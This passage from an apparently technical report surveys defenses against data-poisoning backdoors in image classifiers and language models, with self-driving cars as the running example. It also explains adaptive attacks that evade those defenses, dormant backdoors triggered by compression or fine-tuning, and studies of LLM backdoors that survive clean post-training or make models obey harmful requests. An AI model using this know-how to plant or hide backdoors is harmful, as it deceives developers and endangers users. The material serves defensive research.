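Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), from 2023, trains one model to learn the backdoor and uses it to try to keep the backdoor out of a second. It treats an image as having two routes to its label, one through its real content and one through the trigger. CBD first trains a throwaway model for a few passes over the data, long enough to pick up the trigger but little else. It then trains the final model to be as statistically independent of the first as possible. The length of the first phase matters a great deal, because a throwaway model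 trained for too long also learns real features, and the second phase then pushes the final model away from them. Zhao and Wressnegger note that the original code chooses among three, five and eight passes.

With the Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), a method from 2024, the developer plants its own backdoor. The developer adds a secret trigger to some training images and shifts their labels in a reversible way, for example by moving each one to the next class. When the model is in use, the software adds the secret trigger to every input and reverses the label shift in the model's answer. The developer's backdoor should override the attacker's. In a comparison in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), PDB held the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to about 1%, but clean accuracy was only about 81%, compared with about 90% for an undefended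 model. The car would also have to add the secret trigger to each camera frame without fail, because every answer depends on it.

### Training a model to recognize poison

DBD tries to collect clean samples. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) describe in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, collects poisoned ones instead, on the grounds that a backdoor is easier to learn than the real task. It trains a model that is good at the attacker's rule and bad at everything else, then uses that model to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

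The sorting uses a loss that depends only on p, the probability the model gives to a sample's label, and a constant C:

**reverse cross-entropy = C × (1 − p)**

Unlike ordinary loss, which has no upper limit, this loss always lies between zero and C, so the same cutoff works throughout. HARVEY sets the cutoff at C/2, which means a sample counts as poisoned if the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half.

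1. The team trains an ordinary model for 20 passes and takes the half of the data with the lowest loss as the first suspects.
2. It trains a new reference model on the suspects and makes it unlearn the rest. It sorts the dataset again and keeps the most suspicious half of the new suspects for the next round. The poison becomes more concentrated with each round, and the sorting settles down after about ten.
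3. By then the reference model also flags most clean images of the class the attacker chose. An earlier copy, from the first round, still knows something about real images, so the team uses it to recover the clean ones.
4. It trains the final model from scratch on everything judged clean.

HARVEY and the next method, coreset selection, are technically forms of data screening, but researchers develop both as successors to ABL and DBD and test them side by side.

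Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on six attacks, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned, and report a worst-case ASR below 2% with little loss of accuracy. In their 2026 tests, however, a later attack that used a smooth low-frequency pattern on traffic signs had an ASR of 99.8% despite HARVEY, with 5% of the data poisoned.

### Keeping the samples the model is unsure about

A coreset is a small part of a dataset that trains a model almost as well as the whole. Developers usually select one to save time, often by keeping the samples that are hard for the model, since easy ones add little to its training. Zhao and Wressnegger noticed that this also removes much of the poison, because a model's predictions on triggered samples quickly become confident. Their 2026 method, anti-backdoor coreset selection, builds on this and aims to find enough good clean samples rather than all of them.

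The method measures uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives sample x a probability p(c) for each class c, then:

**H(x) = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)**, summed over the classes

A model that is torn equally between "stop" and "speed limit" has an entropy of 0.69. One that is 99% sure of "speed limit" and gives "stop" the remaining 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy after any single pass is erratic, and late in training the model is certain about most clean samples as well. The selection criterion is therefore an average over T passes:

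**cumulative entropy of x = (1/T) × Σ Hₜ(x)**, with H rescaled after each pass so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the dataset

The procedure has three stages.

1. A warm-up of ten passes determines how many samples to keep. The threshold is the average entropy of the samples the model classifies correctly.
2. Selection takes another 40 passes. After each pass over the full dataset, the program makes the model partly forget the samples it is least sure about, which are mostly clean. It does this by softening their labels. With ten classes, the training target becomes 19% for the given label and 9% for each of the others. This widens the gap between clean and poisoned samples. The program then updates every sample's cumulative entropy, and at the end it keeps those with the highest values.
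3. The team trains a new model from scratch on the samples it kept.

This method makes a model unlearn the data suspected to be clean, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) makes a model unlearn the suspected poison. Unlearning clean data does no harm here because the team discards the model afterward.

The researchers tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, or 2,500 images, and repeated each test five times. The average ASR was 1.8%. The worst was 5.7%, for Adaptive-Blend, an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to evade cluster-based screening. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defense, even though the coresets held only 54% to 58% of the data. The coresets contained no measurable poison for four of the attacks, and about 150 poisoned images for Adaptive-Blend. On traffic signs, the worst ASR was 7.9%. The whole process took 0.75 to 1.25 times as long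 as ordinary training, because the final model trains on less data.

The method also did well in several adaptive tests. In one, the attacker put the trigger on the images with the highest cumulative entropy, hoping the program would keep them. The ASR after the defense rose to between 1.3% and 11.7%, depending on the trigger. In another, the attacker first reduced CIFAR-10 to its most informative half and poisoned that, which left the defender few redundant samples to discard. The ASR stayed below 5%, and clean accuracy fell by one to two points.

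### Giving the backdoor somewhere else to go

Two other methods from 2026 let the model learn the attacker's rule but redirect it. Cluster Segregation Concealment, which Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *CSC*, starts with ordinary training. It groups the features from the first few passes using DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for finding dense clusters, and flags clusters that look abnormal in density or mix of classes. It then gives the flagged samples a new label that stands for no real class and retrains the model's final classifier, so the trigger leads to this new class instead of the attacker's.

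Shi and colleagues report an average attack success rate near zero for twelve attacks on four datasets, with minimal loss of accuracy on clean data. Their method depends on poisoned samples forming their own clusters, and *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows that an attacker can suppress this clustering.

The empty class also has a practical drawback. If the method works as designed, the model no longer classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign, but it doesn't classify it as a stop sign either. A car would need a rule for that result, such as slowing down and relying on its map, and the empty class could then serve as an alarm.

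Zhu and colleagues published their method, decoy shortcuts, in August 2026. It adds a small side branch to the network, two or three layers deep, that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. A trigger is usually a simple, repeated pattern, so the shallow branch learns it first, while the deep main branch is better at learning real objects. After training, the team removes the side branch, which also removes the backdoor.

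Left alone, the main branch would eventually learn the trigger too. Extra terms in the loss therefore push the two branches toward different features and different answers, and keep the side branch on the course it took early in training. During training, the network's answer is a weighted average of the branches' answers, and the weights depend on entropy:

**weight of main branch = H(main) ÷ (H(main) + H(side))**

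The less certain branch gets more weight. If the side branch has already learned some easy clean images, the main branch still has to learn them, so they aren't lost when the side branch is removed. Fixed weights either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy. With 90% of the weight on the main branch, a BadNets-style attack succeeded 92% of the time. With 50%, it never succeeded, but clean accuracy was 82% instead of about 90%.

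The tests covered ten attacks, four of them clean-label, with 10% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 89.4%, compared with 89.8% without a defense, and the ASR was usually 0% and otherwise about 1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ASR averaged 0.01% over five attacks. Training took 27% longer than usual, whereas DBD took 13 times as long on the same machine.

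In two adaptive tests, the attacker knew the defense and the network's design and tuned the trigger on a stand-in model. One trigger made the poison slow to learn, and the other made it hard for the side branch in particular to learn. The second worked as intended on the stand-in, where the ASR was 99.8% in the main branch and 56% in the side branch. When the defender trained a fresh network, the ASR was 0.01% because the side branch learned the trigger first. A trigger tuned to one network may therefore not transfer to another, but this result doesn't show what happens with a trigger that is complex for every network. Zhu and colleagues name attacks with more complex meaning as a possible weakness. Two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, might be such a trigger, since the rule depends on the arrangement of objects rather than a texture.

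### How these defenses fail

Zhao and Wressnegger ran the broadest comparison so far, testing six defenses against the same eight attacks. Besides the methods above, they included V&B, a 2023 method that uses a backdoored model to pick out suspicious examples and then trains on those examples' images without their labels. They counted a defense as failed if the ASR stayed above 50%.

| Training method | Average ASR, CIFAR-10 | Failures, CIFAR-10 | Failures, traffic signs | Accuracy with unpoisoned traffic signs |
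|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% or more | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 98.4% |
| ABL | 25.6% | 2 | 5 | 91.8% |
| DBD | 28.7% | 2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| CBD | 43.9% | 3 | 5 | 80.5% |
| V&B | 21.5% | 2 | 5 | 92.5% |
| HARVEY | 15.3% | 1 | 2 | 98.0% |
| Coreset selection | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 98.1% |

Every earlier method failed against at least one attack on each dataset, but they did not all fail against the same one. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend got past ABL, CBD, V&B and HARVEY, while DBD held its success rate to 6%. A trigger that changes with each image succeeded 99.8% of the time against DBD, but only 3% against ABL. An attacker who knows which defense is in use can therefore pick an attack that works, while one who has to guess may pick one that fails. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, DBD failed against all seven attacks tested.

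Results also varied from run to run. With ABL, the ASR of a trigger that slightly warps the image averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs. The backdoor almost disappeared in some runs and survived intact in others. A carmaker that trains one model can't easily tell which outcome it got without knowing the trigger.

The inventors of the winning method, coreset selection, ran the comparison themselves and used default settings for the other defenses. They did not test decoy shortcuts, and Zhu and colleagues did not test coreset selection, so it isn't clear which of the two is better. Both studies found the older methods unreliable.

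#### Triggers that a model learns slowly

ABL, HARVEY, coreset selection and decoy shortcuts all rely on the model learning the trigger early. An attacker can slow that learning by giving some poisoned samples random labels. Zhao and Wressnegger tried this against coreset selection. When half of the poisoned samples had random labels, an image-dependent trigger worked 71% of the time without the defense and 30% of the time with it. When the labels were consistent, the trigger worked at least 95% of the time without the defense and 1.2% of the time with it.

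The attack becomes a quarter weaker against an undefended model but much stronger against a defended one, which is a good tradeoff for any attacker who expects the defense.

#### Clean-label samples

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image has the correct label, so it contains real evidence for that label as well as the trigger. Its loss can therefore be close to that of a clean image, and hiding the labels reveals no mismatch between image and label. In early tests on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the ASR of one such attack, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image, to 0.1%. But when Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 98% with ABL, 99% with CBD, 76% with DBD and 0% with decoy shortcuts.

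This matters for driving because staged scenes, such as the billboards beside traffic lights, are clean-label attacks. They also use physical objects that look different in every frame, and none of these tests covers that.

#### Very little poison

Most of the tests use poisoning rates of 5% or 10%, far above the 0.5% or so that was enough in the LiDAR and lane experiments. With less poison, a model takes longer to learn the trigger, and poisoned samples stand out less. Coreset selection still kept the ASR below 5% at a rate of 1%, and ABL kept it between 0% and 13% in six attacks.

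If ABL isolates 1% of the training samples and fewer than 1% are poisoned, the model unlearns some clean samples along with the backdoor. For example, if 50 of 50,000 samples are poisoned and ABL isolates 500, at least 450 of those are clean. The team could isolate fewer samples, but it would have to guess how many, since it doesn't know whether any are poisoned.

#### Accuracy lost on clean data

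That last problem affects every team whose suppliers are honest. On the unpoisoned traffic signs, ABL lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and CBD by 18. On unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, ABL scored 37.5%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. DBD discards half the labels whether or not any are false. A team would accept these losses every time it trained a model, even if no attack ever came. Coreset selection lowered accuracy by about one point or less on all three datasets, which is a strong argument for it.

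Averages can hide losses on rare scenes, as they do with filters. Coreset selection has an advantage here because it keeps the examples the model finds difficult. On the two traffic-sign classes that ordinary training handled worst, it did as well as ordinary training or better. It would probably keep a scene of a child running out between parked cars, but it might drop scenes with flashing blue lights, since they are a strong, simple cue that a model learns fast. It may also keep too many accidentally mislabeled examples, because a model tends to be unsure about them. Nobody has tested either effect on driving data.

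#### A low ASR with the wrong answer

An ASR near zero means that the model no longer gives the attacker's answer, but its answer may still be wrong. In the decoy-shortcut results, for example, several ASRs are 0.00%, which is lower than expected even from a model that ignores the trigger. A CIFAR-10 model that is 90% accurate and ignores the trigger makes about 900 mistakes on 9,000 triggered images. If those were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 100 would land on the attacker's class by chance, for an ASR of about 1%.

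The likely explanation is that the main branch still reacts to the trigger by avoiding the attacker's class, because its loss rewards disagreement with the side branch. It may therefore assign some triggered images to other wrong classes. The published tables would not show this, because they give only the ASR and clean accuracy. ABL's unlearning formula may have the same problem, since it pushes the model away from a label without supplying the correct one. A team that tries these methods should also measure accuracy on triggered images, as Khaddaj and colleagues did.

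### Training with a proof

All of these defenses are supported only by experiments, and a new attack can defeat them. Another approach, often called partition aggregation, has a mathematical guarantee. The team splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each input. Each sample belongs to a single part, so an attacker who changes one sample can influence only one model's vote.

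Suppose 250 models vote on an image. "Stop sign" gets 160 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and the other 30 go elsewhere. The most damage a changed sample can do is to move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 100 by two. After 49 changes, the vote is still 111 to 109, and the 50th produces a tie. So changing up to 49 samples can't alter the answer, whatever the trigger looks like and however well the attacker knows the defense. In general:

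**number of changed samples tolerated = largest whole number below (votes for first place − votes for second place) ÷ 2**

The proof holds only if the models do not share a base model trained on the suspect data, and if training gives the same result whenever the data in a part are the same. A changed sample must also stay in its part. If the team assigns images to parts by a hash of their content, altering an image can move it to another part, which affects two votes and cuts the bound to about 25.

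The guarantee covers few frames compared with the number a realistic attack could change. An attacker who poisons 0.1% of a million frames changes 1,000 of them, enough to put four in each of the 250 parts. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models is guaranteed against only 124 changed frames. To cover all 1,000, the team would need more than 2,000 models in complete agreement, each trained on fewer than 500 frames. Models trained on so little data would be inaccurate and often disagree, which would reduce the winning answer's lead and therefore the guarantee. A car would also have to run every model on each frame. Huang and colleagues observe that defenses with proofs are generally weaker in practice than those without.

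The bound guarantees that the vote would have come out the same without the attacker's changes, but not that the answer is correct. The proof does not cover 50 poisoned samples, though an attack with that many might still fail.

A team that knows who contributed each sample could get a stronger guarantee from the same vote by splitting the data by contributor. If everything from one contributor goes into one part, a dishonest contributor can sway only one vote, no matter how many samples they poison. The vote of 160 to 60 would then withstand 49 dishonest contributors instead of 49 poisoned samples. The contributor-aware defense of Dawson and colleagues also relies on a vote, but each of its models is trained on images from every contributor, so this proof doesn't apply to it. Splitting by contributor suits street photos from thousands of volunteers but doesn't help a carmaker with three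 annotation vendors.

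## Inspecting and repairing a finished model

Screening and robust training can both let a backdoor through, so a team may still have to inspect or repair the finished model. Most defenses applied after training are designed for image classifiers, and nearly all need trusted clean data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for backdoors by how much of a picture must change to mislead a classifier. Making a clean classifier read every photograph in a set as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each one, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

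For each class in turn, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of everything else to that class. It adjusts a pattern of colors and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

**altered pixel = (1 − mask) × original pixel + mask × pattern pixel**

The program looks for the pattern and mask that minimize this sum, where t is the class under test:

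**loss for class t on the altered images + λ × sum of all mask values**

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the images to class t, and the second falls as the patch shrinks. The program adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the patch still makes the model assign more than 99% of the images to class t.

This gives one patch per class. The next step is to check whether any patch is suspiciously small, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median:

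**anomaly index = distance of a patch size from the median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)**

If the patch sizes follow a bell curve, the constant makes the index comparable to a count of standard deviations. A patch smaller than the median with an index above 2 is evidence of a backdoor. Suppose a classifier has five classes, and their patches cover 15, 70, 80, 90 and 100 pixels. The median is 80, the distances from it are 65, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10, which the constant scales to 14.8. The 15-pixel patch has an index of 65 ÷ 14.8, or about 4.4, so the team should suspect that class. The 100-pixel patch has an index of only 1.3.

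In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. On German traffic signs, where the attacker's trigger was a 16-pixel white square, the search found a patch of about 15 pixels in the same corner. On two face-recognition models, it found much smaller patches in other parts of the image that also set off the backdoor. The search therefore finds a trigger that works, but it may not be the one the attacker chose.

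A team can also use the patch to repair the model. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, all clean, pasted the patch onto a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. The ASR on the traffic signs fell from 97.4% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Without the patch, the same training left the ASR at 95.7%, because the rule causes almost no errors on clean images.

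The search requires the model's weights and a set of correctly labeled clean images. On a model that recognizes 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Abandoning unpromising classes early cut the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, the full search could take 17 days.

The test has several blind spots:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs, detection failed once the white square covered more than about a fifth of the image, because the attacker's patch was no longer unusually small.
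- **Many backdoors.** If more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own trigger, none of them stood out as an outlier. The search still found the triggers, so a person looking at the patches could have noticed them.
- **Triggers that work on one class only.** If a sticker affects only stop signs, the program has to test every pair of true and false classes. With 43 classes that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.
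- **Triggers that are not patches.** Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that methods of this type assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

In driving, lane detectors pose a more basic obstacle because they output positions, so there is no list of classes to try one by one. A team would first have to decide which wrong outputs to search for, such as all lanes shifting to the left.

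### Pruning and fine-tuning

A developer can try to repair a model without knowing the trigger. The stop-sign experiments had already shown that some neurons became active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that the developer could remove the backdoor by deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) combined this idea with some extra training.

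1. The team runs trusted clean images through the model and records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is on average.
2. It deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a limit it has chosen.
3. It fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

Pruning alone removed the backdoor from a face-recognition model and reduced the ASR from 77% to 13% on a speech model and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector, if the team accepted a loss of 4% in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone was unreliable. Training changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates it, so clean images leave the idle backdoor neurons almost as they were. The combination did better:

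| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, except on traffic signs, where it rose by more than two percentage points. A model is harder to repair after the traffic-sign attack because the attack has no particular target class, so it succeeds whenever the model misclassifies a sign with the trigger.

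Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. The attacker deletes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the rest, then restores the idle neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes this model removes only decoys. On the face model, pruning had no effect on the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning works against this attack because clean images now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR to 0% on the face and speech models and 37% on traffic signs. Someone who only supplies data can't mount this attack, since it involves rebuilding the network and adjusting its weights by hand.

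However, an ordinary poisoning attack doesn't always place the backdoor in idle neurons. In the lane-detection experiments, pruning weakened the backdoor only after making the detector nearly useless on clean roads. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign classifier.

Liu and colleagues add that repair is only attractive if it takes much less time than retraining. In their experiments, repair took minutes, while training a large model took days. A team that still has its dataset and knows which samples are poisoned has less reason to repair the model, since it can remove those samples and retrain.

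### Attention distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD, 2021) compares the attention maps of two copies of the same backdoored model. These maps show how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. NAD computes each map by squaring the layer's activations and summing them across channels at each position.

1. The team fine-tunes the first copy on a small clean set, about 5% of the training data. This copy becomes the teacher.
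2. It trains the second copy, the student, on the same images, with a loss that also penalizes differences between the two sets of attention maps:

**loss = ordinary loss + β × difference between the teacher's and the student's attention maps**

If a layer of the student responds strongly to something the teacher no longer responds to, the second term pushes that response down. The teacher is only an ordinary fine-tuned model and may keep part of the backdoor. Even so, in the experiments in *Neural Attention Distillation*, the student's response to the trigger weakened far more than under standard fine-tuning or pruning.

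In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that models repaired with neural attention distillation (NAD) still had a significant attack success rate (ASR) and lower accuracy on clean inputs. They attribute this to the way NAD compares each attention map only with its counterpart in the other model. Their version also trains the student model to match the relationships among the teacher's maps. Against six attacks, it reduced the ASR by up to 95% more than NAD did.

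### Repairing the model's last layer of features

Pruning methods depend on identifying the neurons that the trigger affects. The ideal measurement is the difference in each neuron's activity with and without the trigger, which researchers call the trigger-activated change. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure this, and the usual substitute measurements often identify the wrong neurons.

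Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it from clean images. They look only at the features in the last layer before the final scores, because a trigger has to change those features in order to change the answer. For each class k, they calculate the shortest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

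**minimize ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j**

Here xᵢ stands for the last-layer features of image i, and wₖ for the weights that turn those features into a score for class k. The condition requires that after the shift, class k scores at least as high as any other class. This problem is convex, meaning it has a single best answer that standard software can find reliably, whereas Neural Cleanse has to search through the whole network for a patch and may find a poor one.

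If one class needs an unusually short shift, the method treats it as the attacker's target. The team then fine-tunes the model so that it gives the correct answer even when the features move in that direction:

**repair loss = loss on clean features + β × loss on the same features shifted by s, both with correct labels**

Because the method does not search for a pixel pattern, it can also handle triggers that are not patches. It identified the target class for an attack that slightly warps the image and for another whose trigger changes with every input. On traffic signs, with 5% of the training data as the clean set, it reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99.0% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

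The detection step depends on a threshold, and Iwahana and colleagues chose different ones for different datasets. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they flagged a class if its shift was at least two standard deviations shorter than average. On Tiny ImageNet they used 3.5. The lower threshold would have flagged a class in a clean model there, whose shift was 2.45 standard deviations shorter than average. A team with a new dataset and no clean model for comparison would have to guess the threshold. All the attacks they tested sent every triggered image to one class and poisoned 10% of the data.

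*Deep Learning Backdoor Defense via Adaptive Trigger Collisions in Latent Space* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses the attacker most relevant to this report, one who manipulates outsourced training data. Its method, ATClean, relies even less on finding the exact trigger. It makes altered images whose features "collide" with those of triggered images, meaning that the model represents both in nearly the same way, even if they look nothing alike. ATClean uses all the network's layers and then fine-tunes the model on these images. In tests with seven attacks, it improved a combined measure of backdoor removal and clean accuracy by about 20% over earlier methods.

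### Filtering inputs while the model is in use

A filter leaves the model unchanged and checks each input before the system acts on the model's output. The best-known example is STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which relies on a strong trigger still working when the rest of the image changes.

1. The software blends the incoming image with a number of clean images, one at a time.
2. The model classifies each blend, and the software calculates the entropy of the result as a measure of the model's uncertainty.
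3. The software averages these values and flags the input if the average is below a threshold:

**average entropy = (1/N) × Σ entropy of blend n**, for N blends

When STRIP blends an ordinary picture of a stop sign with pictures of trucks, trees and other signs, the model's predictions become uncertain and vary from blend to blend. If the stop sign has the attacker's sticker, the model predicts "speed limit" with high confidence for almost every blend. The team uses clean images to set the threshold for flagging an input, based on how many false alarms it can accept. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

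STRIP needs a small clean set and the model's class probabilities but not its weights, so it works even if the supplier keeps the model secret. For a car, the main difficulty is speed. With a camera running at 30 frames per second and 100 blends per frame, the software would have to make 3,000 extra classifications per second. A 1% false-alarm rate would also mean a false alarm about every three seconds, so the car would need a safe way to handle flagged frames without braking.

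The method also fails if blending disables the trigger or if the trigger doesn't always lead to the same answer. A pattern that an attacker computed for one image may stop working once that image is blended with another. If the false label depends on the true class, the model's answers vary across the blends as they would for a clean input.

### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images, because a program can't change a word by a small amount and check whether it is getting closer to the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that gets candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on three regularities in backdoored models.

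Language models memorize parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorize the poisoned samples especially well. When researchers prompted backdoored models with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, they often reproduced fragments of poisoned samples, sometimes including the trigger.

A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the next one, concentrates on the trigger in a distinctive pattern, almost regardless of the surrounding words. The output also becomes much less random. An ordinary request for a poem has many possible answers, but with the trigger present the model may give the same sentence every time.

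Finally, part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model, and in some models a single fragment of a word is enough. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects memorized text, extracts suspicious strings, scores them against these patterns and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It runs the model without training it and needs no information about the trigger or the planted behavior. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, with and without planted backdoors. The company reports that the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but the announcement gives no figures for either, so a team can't tell how much to trust a clean result.

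Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It has more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, since that code differs each time. The scanner needs the model files, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images as well as text, such as a driving model that answers questions about camera images.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it does | Access | Clean data |
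|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detects, and can repair | Weights | Correctly labeled images; 10% of the training set for repair |
| Fine-Pruning | Repairs | Weights, and the ability to train | A validation set |
| NAD | Repairs | Weights, and the ability to train | About 5% of the training set |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Detects and repairs | Weights, and the ability to train | 5% of the training set |
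| STRIP | Filters inputs | Class probabilities | A small set for blending and for setting the threshold |
| Microsoft's scanner | Detects | Model files | No training data from the developer |

The screening method Meta-Sift can select at most about five percent of the training set. If that selection includes a few poisoned frames, the team would be repairing the model with data that trains the backdoor into it.

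### Repairs that don't last

A low ASR after repair shows that the model no longer responds to the trigger, but the model may still retain what it learned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by taking models repaired with various methods and training them a little more on data with a very small number of poisoned samples. The backdoors came back quickly. The researchers also found a way to reactivate backdoors by sending queries to the repaired model, without changing its weights.

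According to the researchers, a few training steps could restore the backdoor because the repaired model's weights were still close to those of the backdoored model. For comparison, they repaired models using the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender normally can't do, and those models resisted the same retraining. Lasting repair is therefore possible, and the researchers propose achieving it by pushing the weights further from those of the backdoored model.

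This is a practical problem for a team that buys data regularly. Suppose the team repairs a backdoored model in spring and updates it in autumn with new images from the same supplier. A few poisoned images might restore the backdoor, even if they were far too few to plant one in a fresh model.

#### Backdoors that compression switches on

Car makers often compress a model before installing it so that it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer. They may store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or delete some weights (pruning). In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that stay dormant until the model is compressed. In one CIFAR-10 model, the trigger worked 0.4% of the time before compression and 99.99% of the time after routine pruning removed half of the network.

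Testing the full model would have found nothing wrong with it. Repairing it before compression often didn't help. The attack success rate after compression was still 83% for a model repaired with Fine-Pruning and 27% for one repaired with NAD.

Yang and colleagues propose a repair for both dormant and ordinary backdoors. It first trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images. As the copy unlearns the real classes, it predicts the attacker's target class more often, which reveals the target. The method then trains the original model on a small clean set so that, for images outside the target class, the target's score stays well below the highest score among the other classes. This larger gap is meant to prevent a trigger or the small errors from compression from changing the prediction. Finally, the method deletes the connections to the target class that changed most and fine-tunes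 the model briefly. After this repair and compression, the ASR of the dormant backdoor was 1.5%.

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pretrained models that behaved almost like clean ones and evaded existing detectors. The backdoor became active when a user fine-tuned the model for their own task. The attacker had simulated this fine-tuning in advance and chosen the weights so that it would activate the backdoor.

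The attackers in these experiments prepare the model's weights, so they threaten a team that downloads a base model more than one that only buys images. Given the results, though, any team should inspect the version of the model that goes into the car, after all fine-tuning and compression, because testing an earlier version may reveal little about it.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

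Many teams train a model in several stages and trust the data for the last stages more than the data for the first. Two 2026 studies of language models seem to disagree about whether clean training in the later stages removes backdoors planted in the early ones.

In October, Hu and colleagues reported that the backdoor they had planted in command-line agents by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text survived three later, clean stages of training. These were training on example conversations, then preference training (which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked), and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

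The headline success rate of 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the attacker's command. This measure, called Pass@32, can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every answer had an independent 8% chance of containing the command, Pass@32 would be 93%. The share of individual answers that contained the command, Pass@1, is therefore worth checking:

| Largest model, after each stage | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
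|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Clean example conversations | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| Clean preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

About half of the individual answers contained the command, so this backdoor was strong. With the rare string of symbols as the trigger, however, Pass@1 was only 1.8%. Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

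The first clean stage made the backdoor much more effective. Before that stage, the model hadn't learned the required response format, so it rarely produced a usable command. The clean conversations taught it how to act, and it then acted on the false rule too. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while poisoned sample conversations that demonstrated it produced 3.2%.

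The June study, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. The researchers poisoned a later training stage, in which models learn from examples to refuse harmful requests. With 2% of the 4,500 examples poisoned, a trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero in all four models, whether the researchers trained directly on the pairs of answers or used them to train a reward model that scored the main model's answers.

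Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training deactivated the backdoor without erasing it, because poison in the next stage could bring it back. On their smallest model, with direct preference training, they measured the following:

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

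These figures alone are weak evidence, since poisoned preference pairs could plant a backdoor on their own. The experiments with a reward model are more convincing. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it led to a high ASR in the larger models if the refusal examples had also been poisoned. But when the researchers added a clean stage of direct preference training between the two poisoned stages, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor. Some clean training may therefore do more than deactivate a backdoor.

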